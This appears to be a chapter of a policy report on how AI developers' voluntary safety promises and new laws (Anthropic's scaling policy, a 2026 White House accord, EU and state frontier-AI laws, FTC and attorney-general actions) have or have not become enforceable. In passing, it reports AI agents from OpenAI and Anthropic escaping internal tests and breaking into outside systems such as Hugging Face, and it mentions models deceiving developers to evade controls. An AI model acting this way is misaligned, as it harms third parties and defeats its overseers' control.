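Anthropic made the best-known promise to pause developing models in its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels of danger, like the containment levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and set security and release rules for each level. Anthropic would pause if it became able to build models faster than it could meet the rules for them.

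| Version | When Anthropic would stop | What let it off |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever it could not meet the safety rules for a model's level | An extreme emergency, such as reckless development by a rogue state, and only after consulting governments |
| 2.0, October 2024 | If a model in training crossed a danger threshold before the required security was ready | A rival crossing the threshold without similar safeguards; Anthropic would then admit the risk and press for regulation |
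| 2.2, May 2025 | The same | The security required at the third level no longer had to stop the most sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | It would consider a delay if it led the field and the risk of catastrophe was significant | Not having a significant lead |

The 2026 change widened an exception to its commitments that Anthropic had given itself in 2024. The original exception applied only if a rival was being reckless. Under version 3.0, it applies even if a rival is only close behind.

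The promise had some effect while it lasted. In May 2025 Anthropic applied the third level's protections to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. The protections included filters that blocked dangerous questions and tighter security for the model's weights. Staff already knew from the policy what they would need to build, which probably made it easier to have the protections ready. But days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the security rule the model would have to meet. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the company would have met the original one.

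Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the 2026 change to *Time* by saying that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while competitors raced ahead. The company argued that if it stopped, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It also wrote that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the security needed at the highest levels might be more than any single company could achieve, and that governments had been slower to act than it had hoped in 2023.

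Anthropic's new policy commits the company to less than the old one did. In exchange, Anthropic promised regular reports on the risks of its models, outside review of some of those reports, and a public list of safety goals. The new policy is easier to check, and the panel for the AI Safety Index gave Anthropic credit for these promises.

One reviewer on the panel wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute wants Anthropic to restore the promise. Critics can also point out that Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, so their existence was hardly a new reason to withdraw it. A promise to pause is most useful when pausing would hurt the developer most, which will usually be when rivals are close.

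The condition that Anthropic have a significant lead may also be nearly impossible to meet. If the few months that usually separate American developers don't count as one, the policy will almost never require the company even to consider a delay.

Anthropic's argument about consequences is still serious. If it had stopped alone for a year, its rivals would probably have continued, and some of them had worse safety records. But this also means that the 2023 promise was never going to hold in the situation Anthropic wrote it for, unless a law or an agreement stopped the others too, so people who trusted the company because of that promise trusted it too much.

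Public concern didn't stop Anthropic from giving up its pledge either. Fear of AI held steady from 2025 to 2026, so people were very probably just as worried when the company dropped the pledge. Few people knew the policy existed, and a worried customer probably wouldn't have noticed the change.

Anthropic paused some training in August 2026 and delayed its next model in the autumn, after it had dropped its unconditional 2023 promise to pause. That promise had never led it to announce a pause. A developer's promise to stop seems to be a poor guide to whether it will, at least when its own models have just broken into other companies' systems.

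### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework under which it might relax its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the risk has really changed, say publicly that it is making an adjustment, and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall danger of severe harm. Its safeguards must also stay more protective than the other developer's.

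As written, this clause is stricter than Anthropic's current policy, because OpenAI can use it only after a rival releases something dangerous. But OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions are met. The index's reviewers also criticise a rule that lets OpenAI's leadership override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews such decisions.

The larger problem is that when several companies have similar clauses, one careless developer could lead all the others to loosen their promises. Suppose that xAI releases a model with almost no protection against misuse in biology. OpenAI concludes that blocking every dangerous question no longer does much good, and relaxes its filters while keeping them tighter than xAI's. Google compares itself with both and relaxes its filters a little too. OpenAI and Google can each say that they added very little risk, because xAI's release had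 already created most of it.

Strict filters against a single danger may be pointless if the same help is freely available elsewhere, and a company could defend the clause on that ground. The argument is less convincing for a whole safety framework, because a rival's model may be dangerous in one field and harmless in others. OpenAI's duty to announce any adjustment is the most useful part of the clause, since it would at least let outsiders object.

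### The accord of September 2026

Fewer companies signed the 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence than signed the 2023 commitments. Mascellino reports that the signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed in 2023, did not sign the accord.

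The accord asks each company for four layers of control:

- technical controls that monitor what models can do during training and use, especially in hacking, biology and chemistry, and that keep them from entering other systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and has problems fixed;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
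- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

This is a better design than Responsible Care's original one, in which chemical companies graded themselves. But the accord has no penalties and gives no government body the power to enforce it, and a company that leaves loses only some goodwill. Trump called it "morally" binding. House Speaker Mike Johnson described it as voluntary and said, "It sets forth expectations," according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

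The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when members of the White House task force met the companies. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House announced afterwards that the companies had agreed to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how they would introduce controls on their models' alignment, all by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each company also "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet" by that date to review its compliance.

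A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who has never seen its models. The standards the auditor would apply are due a month later, and each company may end up writing its own. The White House didn't say what would happen to a company that missed a deadline, so the duty to hire an auditor is now fairly clear but still not binding.

Meeting the deadline would take much more change at some companies than at others. Anthropic already has METR working inside its offices. OpenAI has started to let in "at least some form of embedded evaluators", as Zvi puts it in *AI #197*. Both could probably meet the deadline with arrangements made before December. xAI had no advisory, audit or oversight body when the institute's panel reviewed it, so a real audit there would be a considerable change. Meta's framework gave its board no power over releases, and the accord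 wouldn't necessarily change that, because it calls for the board committee to see that problems are fixed but doesn't mention stopping a release.

Public concern may have contributed to the accord, since the White House would have had less reason to arrange a signing ceremony if voters had been indifferent. Incidents disclosed by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are a more obvious source of its content, since they closely match the passage about models entering systems in unintended ways. The accord could also reduce the demand for a law, as voluntary environmental programmes did in the experiments with voters and officials. However, the signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

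### When a broken promise can end up in court

A company can usually break a voluntary promise without legal consequences, but it may face them if it used the promise to mislead customers, wrote it into a contract, or repeated it to investors.

Since 1938 the FTC has been able to act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that would affect their choices. If a developer advertised that outsiders test every model before release, then released one without that testing, the FTC could argue that its customers had paid for something they didn't get.

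The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It can obtain an order that forbids the company from repeating the deception, often for 20 years, and breaking that order can lead to a large fine. Facebook paid its $5 billion fine for breaking such an order, which had settled an FTC complaint that Facebook told users they could keep information private and then shared it. Facebook's voluntary promise about privacy became binding only after the company had broken it and the FTC had spent years on the case.

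Deception law would be harder to use against a weak safety framework. A company that says it "typically" repeats its tests has promised too little for anyone to prove that it lied. The law also doesn't stop a company from announcing a weaker policy first, as Anthropic did in February 2026. It would also be hard to show that a person who uses a chatbot to write letters chose it because of a policy on biological weapons. A side effect of the law is that companies are legally safer if they promise less.

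A contract can bind a developer more firmly than a policy on its website, which is rarely a contract because readers give nothing in return for it. A business customer could insist on outside testing as a condition of purchase and sue if the developer skipped it. Public officials can bargain too. In October 2025, OpenAI accepted several conditions so that the attorneys general of Delaware and California would not oppose its plan to restructure. One condition concerned a safety committee with the power to halt a model's release. The attorneys general had this influence under charity law because a charity controlled OpenAI, but that law gives them no such influence over most other developers.

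Securities law protects people who buy shares. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in 2018, Boeing assured the public that the aircraft was as safe as any that had ever flown, although it knew of a problem with the flight control software. In 2022 it paid $200 million to settle charges that it had misled investors, without admitting or denying them. Anthropic became open to similar claims when it held its initial public offering in November 2026. American law shields many honest forecasts by listed companies, but not those made in such an offering.

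Investors who sue an AI developer over a false statement about safety can win only if the statement mattered to the share price, and courts often dismiss general claims about caring for safety as empty talk. Any damages go to shareholders, not to people harmed by a model. Investors might also object if a company keeps a safety promise at the expense of profits. Securities law therefore encourages developers to describe their risks accurately more than to reduce them.

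California and the European Union have begun to require some developers to publish safety frameworks, which gives regulators there a more direct way to act than these older laws do.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

On 30 September 2026, the day after the accord, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The inquiry had reportedly been under way for months (Keith 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*), so it probably began before the accord and that autumn's polls, though we don't know what prompted it. The FTC told ABC News it was looking into unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers.

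The FTC later subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. A source told Axios that the agency wanted marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and that it planned to seek testimony from top executives. The request for marketing materials suggests that investigators want to compare what the companies told customers with what they did. If so, the inquiry could become the first serious American test of whether a developer's safety claims are enforceable.

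The FTC's inquiry could also end without any action. At the start of October the agency had not said whether it had found a violation or what it might do. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, belongs to the White House task force overseeing the accord, and the president, who set up the task force, wants companies to police themselves. State officials are more independent of the White House. The day before Engadget reported the subpoenas, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, claiming it had violated consumer protection laws.

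## Where has concern about AI become enforceable law?

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws specifically for developers of highly capable AI models. The three state laws mostly require developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The EU's law is stronger because officials can take a model off the market. By early December 2026, no regulator had announced a fine under any of these four laws. Two other California laws cover people who audit AI companies.

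| Law | Who must comply | Enforcer | Highest penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Anyone offering such a model in the EU, with extra duties for the most powerful | European Commission | 3% of yearly sales, or €15 million if that is more | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
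| New York RAISE Act | Much the same companies | Attorney general, with a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same companies | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Auditors who want official recognition | Government Operations Agency | Loss of recognition | January 2027; criteria due by January 2028 |
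| California AB 1405 | Auditors who check compliance with state AI laws | Government Operations Agency | Removal from the state register | January 2029 |

### The European law and its first investigations

The AI Act sets basic duties for providers of every general-purpose model and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk", those that could cause large-scale harm. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists both. Every provider must document its model, tell companies that build on it what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also test it, have people attack it to find weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from hackers. These extra duties apply even if the provider releases the model openly.

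European law presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. DLA Piper (2025) points out that California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26, so the European rules cover more models.

A company can show that it complies by following a code of practice that independent experts wrote in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show in another way that it meets them.

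The European Commission can order a company to reduce a risk and, in extreme cases, can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission is also building its own test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on what developers report. The state laws in the table give officials no comparable power over a model.

The European Commission first used its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act in late August 2026, less than a month after it got them. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal questions, one to developers of advanced models about safety, security and outside testing, and the other to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. A company can be fined for false or incomplete answers, and the Commission can test the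 model itself if the answers aren't enough.

In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the European Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies, though perhaps not until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies. It is unclear whether the AI Act covers the escapes, because it exempts some research and the agents escaped during internal tests. Bloomberg's sources think the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risks. If the Commission and the courts agree, the law will apply to what developers do before release, which is the work outsiders see least.

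The European public's influence on these rules is unclear. The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, had none for general-purpose models, and lawmakers wrote most of them after ChatGPT had made the technology famous. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation instead, partly to protect European developers, but lost. ChatGPT clearly put the subject on the agenda, which is stronger evidence of attention to AI than of fear of it.

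### How California went from a veto to a law

In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener got a much stricter bill, SB 1047, through California's legislature. It would have forbidden a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths. Developers would also have needed a way to shut their models down completely and, from 2026, a yearly outside audit. If a violation led to serious harm, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, and more for a repeat violation.

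Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than on how people used them, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He then set up a group of experts, whose final report in June 2025 emphasised transparency. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, Wiener put the report's findings into a new bill, SB 53, the following month.

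In mid-2025 the new bill still required yearly audits by independent third parties, according to LegiPlex's summary, but the final law doesn't. The final law also lacks the earlier ban on releasing dangerous models, the shutdown requirement and the fines linked to training costs. An analysis by the California State Assembly called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025) reports that Wiener had tailored the bill to win Newsom's support, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing its predecessor.

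Between SB 1047 and SB 53, the legislation changed much more than the positions of Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI did. In 2024, Anthropic said only that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its drawbacks, but it endorsed SB 53 outright. Meta had fought SB 1047 and called SB 53 a positive step after Newsom signed it. OpenAI had also opposed SB 1047, and it welcomed SB 53's provisions for accepting federal rules in place of some state ones.

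Representative Ro Khanna has more clearly changed sides. He was one of eight Californian members of Congress who asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. By November 2026 he had co-sponsored a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

Both sides used polls in the fight over SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found in three polls that between 59% and 70% of Californians supported the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, found 28% in favour and 46% against. The difference probably comes mostly from how each group described the bill, since few voters would have read it.

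There is little sign that polls influenced SB 53 either. The legislature's reasons for passing it, set out at the start of the law, include the experts' report, testimony at hearings and advances in what models can do, but no surveys. The closest they come to public concern is a hope that transparency will increase public trust, and the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) makes the same point. Organised groups had a more visible part. The California Legislature lists three as the bill's sponsors, two of which had also sponsored SB 1047.

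Public concern could have helped SB 53 to pass, since a governor who has vetoed a popular bill may well want to sign a milder one. But it didn't save any of the provisions that developers most disliked. This is close to what Gilens and Page would predict, since a popular bill failed while much of the industry opposed it, and a milder one passed once the industry could accept it.

### A company's own policy, with a fine attached

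SB 53 turned the voluntary safety framework into a legal duty. According to its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice, but not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. A large frontier developer must now write, publish and comply with a framework that covers ten subjects, including danger thresholds, the security of model weights, the use of outside assessors and the risks of using a model inside the company.

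SB 53 doesn't set thresholds or specify what must happen when a model crosses one. The developer decides both, and the state can fine it for breaking its own rules. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, made the first public accusation of this kind, claiming that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim*, 2026). OpenAI denied it. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune that under SB 53 a company basically has to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

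SB 53 has a duty, an enforcer and a penalty, but it only partly meets the fourth requirement of a binding commitment, that the developer can't get out of it. A developer must have a framework but can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unconditional promise to pause would therefore be lawful if the company followed that procedure.

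The rule against false statements is probably stronger. A developer may not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk from its models or about whether it follows its framework, unless its statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Officials don't have to show that the statement could affect a customer's choices, as they would under ordinary consumer law.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. The definition is narrow. It covers deaths and injuries from loss of control of a model or theft of its weights, and harm from a catastrophe, which the law defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls,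 but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the Hugging Face attack, the most alarming AI incident of the year, qualified.

The public may not learn about the incidents that do qualify. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the emergency office will publish only anonymous totals, starting in January 2027.

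SB 53 also sets no fines for smaller developers that break its rules. Those with revenue of $500 million or less must report incidents, tell the truth about catastrophic risks and publish basic facts about each new frontier model, but the clause on fines covers only large frontier developers. A smaller company that broke these rules might still face a case under another law.

### New York's smaller fines and Illinois's audits

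Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She had objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments brought it close to SB 53. They also cut the maximum fines by 90%, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports. Legislators had already removed an audit requirement before the bill reached Hochul.

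The final law is still stricter than California's in some respects. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that large developers must file a disclosure statement every two years and pay for the new office that oversees them. That office, in the state's Department of Financial Services, can write further rules, including extra reporting requirements, so it could tighten the law without another vote in the legislature. But Culpepper would expect companies to have the most influence in this kind of quiet rule-making.

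Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 7 July 2026, kept the audit requirement that California and New York had dropped. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the only one of the three state laws to require yearly independent audits. The audits begin in January 2028. The auditor must know frontier AI safety and have no financial conflict of interest, according to Greenberg Traurig, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report. Wilson Sonsini notes that the auditor can see unredacted versions of what the company publishes.

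The Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a developer has substantially done what its own framework requires. The audit should therefore show whether a company has kept its commitments, but an honest auditor could still approve a company that follows a weak framework.

Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law a few days before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the attack can't be why he signed it. Earlier public concern may have helped the law pass, but Illinois also had two existing laws to copy, and several of the largest developers already published most of what it requires.

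### Rules for auditors that nobody has to hire

Newsom signed two more AI laws on 9 September 2026, at the height of that summer's alarm about AI, but neither law requires developers to do anything about their models.

SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The final text, published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that no developer has to hire one. In his office's statement, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, nevertheless presented it as a landmark law that shows California "taking the lead".

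CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that one earlier draft of the bill would have given developers some protection in court. If an approved organisation had certified a model that later injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Another draft would have created a state commission on AI safety. On 24 August, about five weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, legislators removed the commission and the plan for the state to write its own safety standards. The Senate then approved the weakened bill by 37 votes to none.

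A judge or jury may still consider a voluntary audit when someone sues over harm from an AI system. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, complained that this could push companies into getting audits to protect themselves. If so, the law would work better than its text suggests. But the group also welcomed the August amendments in its letter, which suggests its members had gained from them.

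Under AB 1405, from 2029 only people on a state register may carry out the audits that California's AI laws require, and they must avoid conflicts of interest. Those laws do not yet require audits of frontier developers. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, whereas the final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit.

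Rules on independence address a real problem, because an outside body that depends on a developer for its tools is only partly independent. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of access to an AI model, which OpenAI supplied free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The model belonged to the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. This doesn't show that METR's findings were wrong, and METR may have had no better way to read so many records.

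The two laws give California a way to recognise competent auditors, which could make a later audit requirement easier to pass. One would also expect laws like these if public alarm has more effect on whether politicians sign something called an AI safety law than on what the law contains.

### California takes OpenAI to court

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and then served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", saying that OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

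The lawsuit relies on much older law. Bonta claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke a statute against unfair or fraudulent business practices. He wants a judge to order the company to change how it works and give up profits from the practices he calls risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Neither news report mentions a claim under SB 53, although the attorney general is the only official who can enforce it.

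One likely reason is that SB 53 offers him little. It caps fines at $1 million per violation, and he would have to show that OpenAI broke its own framework, hid a reportable incident or made a false statement. The older laws let him argue that the testing itself was wrong. SB 53 may still have helped indirectly, since a published framework gives prosecutors a written standard to compare with the company's conduct.

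OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. The complaint about being singled out is reasonable, since Anthropic's models also broke into other organisations, but it is a weak defence against the claim that OpenAI's tests were careless.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, went further and requested a temporary order to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If a court granted such an order, it would limit development more than any of the state laws written for AI. Both cases came soon after the attack, which supplies most of the known facts in California's complaint. Public concern gives an elected attorney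 general a further reason to sue, but the attack was the basis for Bonta's case.

### What a developer with $600 million in revenue must do

Cedar is a hypothetical American developer with yearly revenue of $600 million. It has trained a new model with 2 × 10^26 operations and sells access in Europe and in all three states. It is therefore just large enough for the full duties to apply in all of these places.

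| Place | In 2027 | In 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Document the model; publish a summary of its training data; test it, reduce serious risks and secure it; report serious incidents | The same |
| California | Publish and follow a framework; publish a safety report with each new model; send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use; report critical incidents within 15 days | The same; Cedar may hire a recognised verifier but doesn't have to |
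| New York | Much the same as California, but with 72 hours to report incidents; file a disclosure statement and pay towards the state's oversight office | The same; renew the statement every two years |
| Illinois | The duties that start with the law, probably including safety reports for new models | Publish and follow a framework; hire an independent auditor every year and publish the results |

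Most of this work overlaps. Cedar can use nearly the same framework in all three states, and California accepts the technical report that developers usually publish with a model. Cedar would probably organise its incident reporting around New York's deadline, which is the shortest. The largest new task is the Illinois audit. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that the three laws effectively cover every major frontier developer in the world, so one state's audit requirement could affect the whole industry.

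Suppose Cedar promises in its framework not to release any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, and in May 2027 its tests can't rule out that a new model could do so. If Cedar releases the model anyway, California can fine it $1 million, about 15 hours of its revenue, for breaking its own framework. New York could add a similar amount if it proves a violation there. Cedar would comply with California's law if it instead loosened the promise before the release, published its reasons and summarised the worrying test results in its safety report.

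In Europe, changing the framework wouldn't be enough, because Cedar has a separate duty to reduce the risk. The Commission could fine it about $18 million and, in an extreme case, keep the model off the European market. Cedar could still sell it in the United States.

None of the three states sets a level of danger at which a developer must stop training or releasing a model. SB 1047 came closest, with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, and the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed had a similar ban. Neither ban appears in the laws that replaced those bills.

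Disclosure alone can change what companies do, as it seems to have done with toxic releases from American factories. But AI developers are much harder to compare than factories were, because their safety frameworks use different thresholds and tests. Illinois takes a small step toward making them comparable by requiring risk summaries in a machine-readable format, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

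### Deepfakes, data centers and a delay in Europe

Legislators have been quicker and stricter with harms that have obvious victims. In October 2023 a classmate used AI to make fake nude pictures of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, and several other girls. Berry and her mother campaigned for a law. Only two members of the House voted against the Take It Down Act, and President Trump signed it in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, online platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the FTC can act against those that don't.

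Around the start of 2026, users of X got xAI's chatbot Grok to undress real women and children in photographs. California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter in January (Reuters, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). The European Commission investigated whether X had properly assessed Grok's risks, acting under the EU's law on online platforms rather than the AI Act (The Brussels Times, *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images*). xAI restricted the feature within weeks. Compared with the 2023 pause letter, the demand was specific, the victims were real people, and xAI could comply without giving up its main business.

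The EU also changed the AI Act. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the Act did not include a ban on sexual deepfakes, but lawmakers added one after the Grok scandal. The amendments came into force in July 2026, and since 2 December they have banned AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Given the order of events, the scandal was very likely a cause of the ban.

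The same amendments delayed the rules for "high-risk" AI, which includes systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school. Most of these rules were due to apply from August 2026 and will now apply from December 2027. Those for AI built into products such as medical devices will apply from August 2028, a year later than planned. In 2025, Airbus, Mistral and dozens of other European companies had asked for a two-year pause. The amendments did not delay the duties for general-purpose models.

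The same lawmakers, facing the same public, added the ban and postponed the high-risk rules in one set of amendments, which makes the two decisions unusually easy to compare. A person in a fake nude picture knows what has happened, while someone wrongly rejected by a hiring program will usually never find out. The ban also hurt few respectable businesses, whereas the high-risk rules affect thousands. However, the high-risk rules are much more complicated, and the technical standards companies need to follow them were late, so some delay might have been sensible even if the public had been paying close attention.

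Data centers are the other case where opposition quickly turned into rules. In November 2026 American voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting them, by Crowell & Moring's count. Voters approve the text of a ballot measure themselves, so companies have less chance to bargain over it than they had with SB 1047 or SB 813. Voters also had specific demands, either fewer data centers nearby or stricter conditions on them.

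These measures limit the AI industry more directly than any state's frontier law, but only in particular places. A developer that can't build in one county can try another, or rent computing power elsewhere. If enough places refuse, training could become slower and more expensive for everyone. That would affect careful developers as much as careless ones, because both need electricity and land.

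## Why has the United States passed no national law on frontier AI?

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law written for the developers of frontier models, although members of both parties had proposed several. The main obstacles were a dispute over whether a national law should override stricter state laws and President Trump's opposition to most restrictions on American AI companies. His administration nevertheless reviews some new models before release, and in June 2026 it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models. It relied on powers that Congress had created for other purposes.

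### A reporting duty that one signature ended

President Joe Biden imposed the first national duty on frontier developers through an executive order in October 2023. It required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, how they protected its weights, and what their red-teaming had found. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from companies for national defence. The order gave nobody the power to stop a release. No publicly known model had clearly crossed the threshold by the end of 2024, so the duty probably did little to change how companies built their models.

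Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the Republican platform had promised. A new president could cancel the duty in a day, though the developers it bound could not.

The industry's position had also changed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, and that the federal government later opposed state attempts to regulate them.

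### Repeated attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The bill was a good opportunity for preemption (overriding state laws with a national one) because it needed only a simple majority in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, a result that Carnegie Endowment's *The State of State AI Law* (2025) calls a dramatic collapse.

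The margin of the vote to remove the moratorium exaggerates the opposition to it. Senator Ted Cruz, its main champion, voted for removal once a compromise had collapsed and the moratorium was bound to lose. Seventeen Republican governors had objected to the moratorium, and Senator Marsha Blackburn abandoned the compromise because she thought it did too little to protect children and musicians. The vote is therefore better evidence of concern about state powers and familiar harms than of fear of frontier models.

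Supporters of preemption next tried and failed to attach it to the annual defence bill. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state's law, and Illinois adopted its own law on frontier models seven months later.

In June 2026 two members of the House proposed the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that would have placed national duties on large developers and, in exchange, blocked state laws on model development for three years. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preempting state laws, according to the Institute for Law & AI. He persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her.

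*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two technology trade groups among the draft act's supporters, and consumer groups and the country's main union federation among the critics of its preemption clause. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and the other leaders of a Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". The same week, one frontier developer published a similar plan, which would have written the California, New York and Illinois laws into national law and then preempted the states (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026).

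There is a reasonable case for a single standard. A company that must satisfy many states may spend its effort on paperwork instead of safety, and one state's mistake can affect users everywhere. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act, the bill that followed in July, made this argument in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that contrasted the bill with a "fifty-state patchwork". But the three state laws on frontier models already overlap heavily, so the argument is stronger for AI law in general than for these laws. A weak national standard would also remove the only American rules that now apply to frontier developers.

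### September 2026, when alarm met an election calendar

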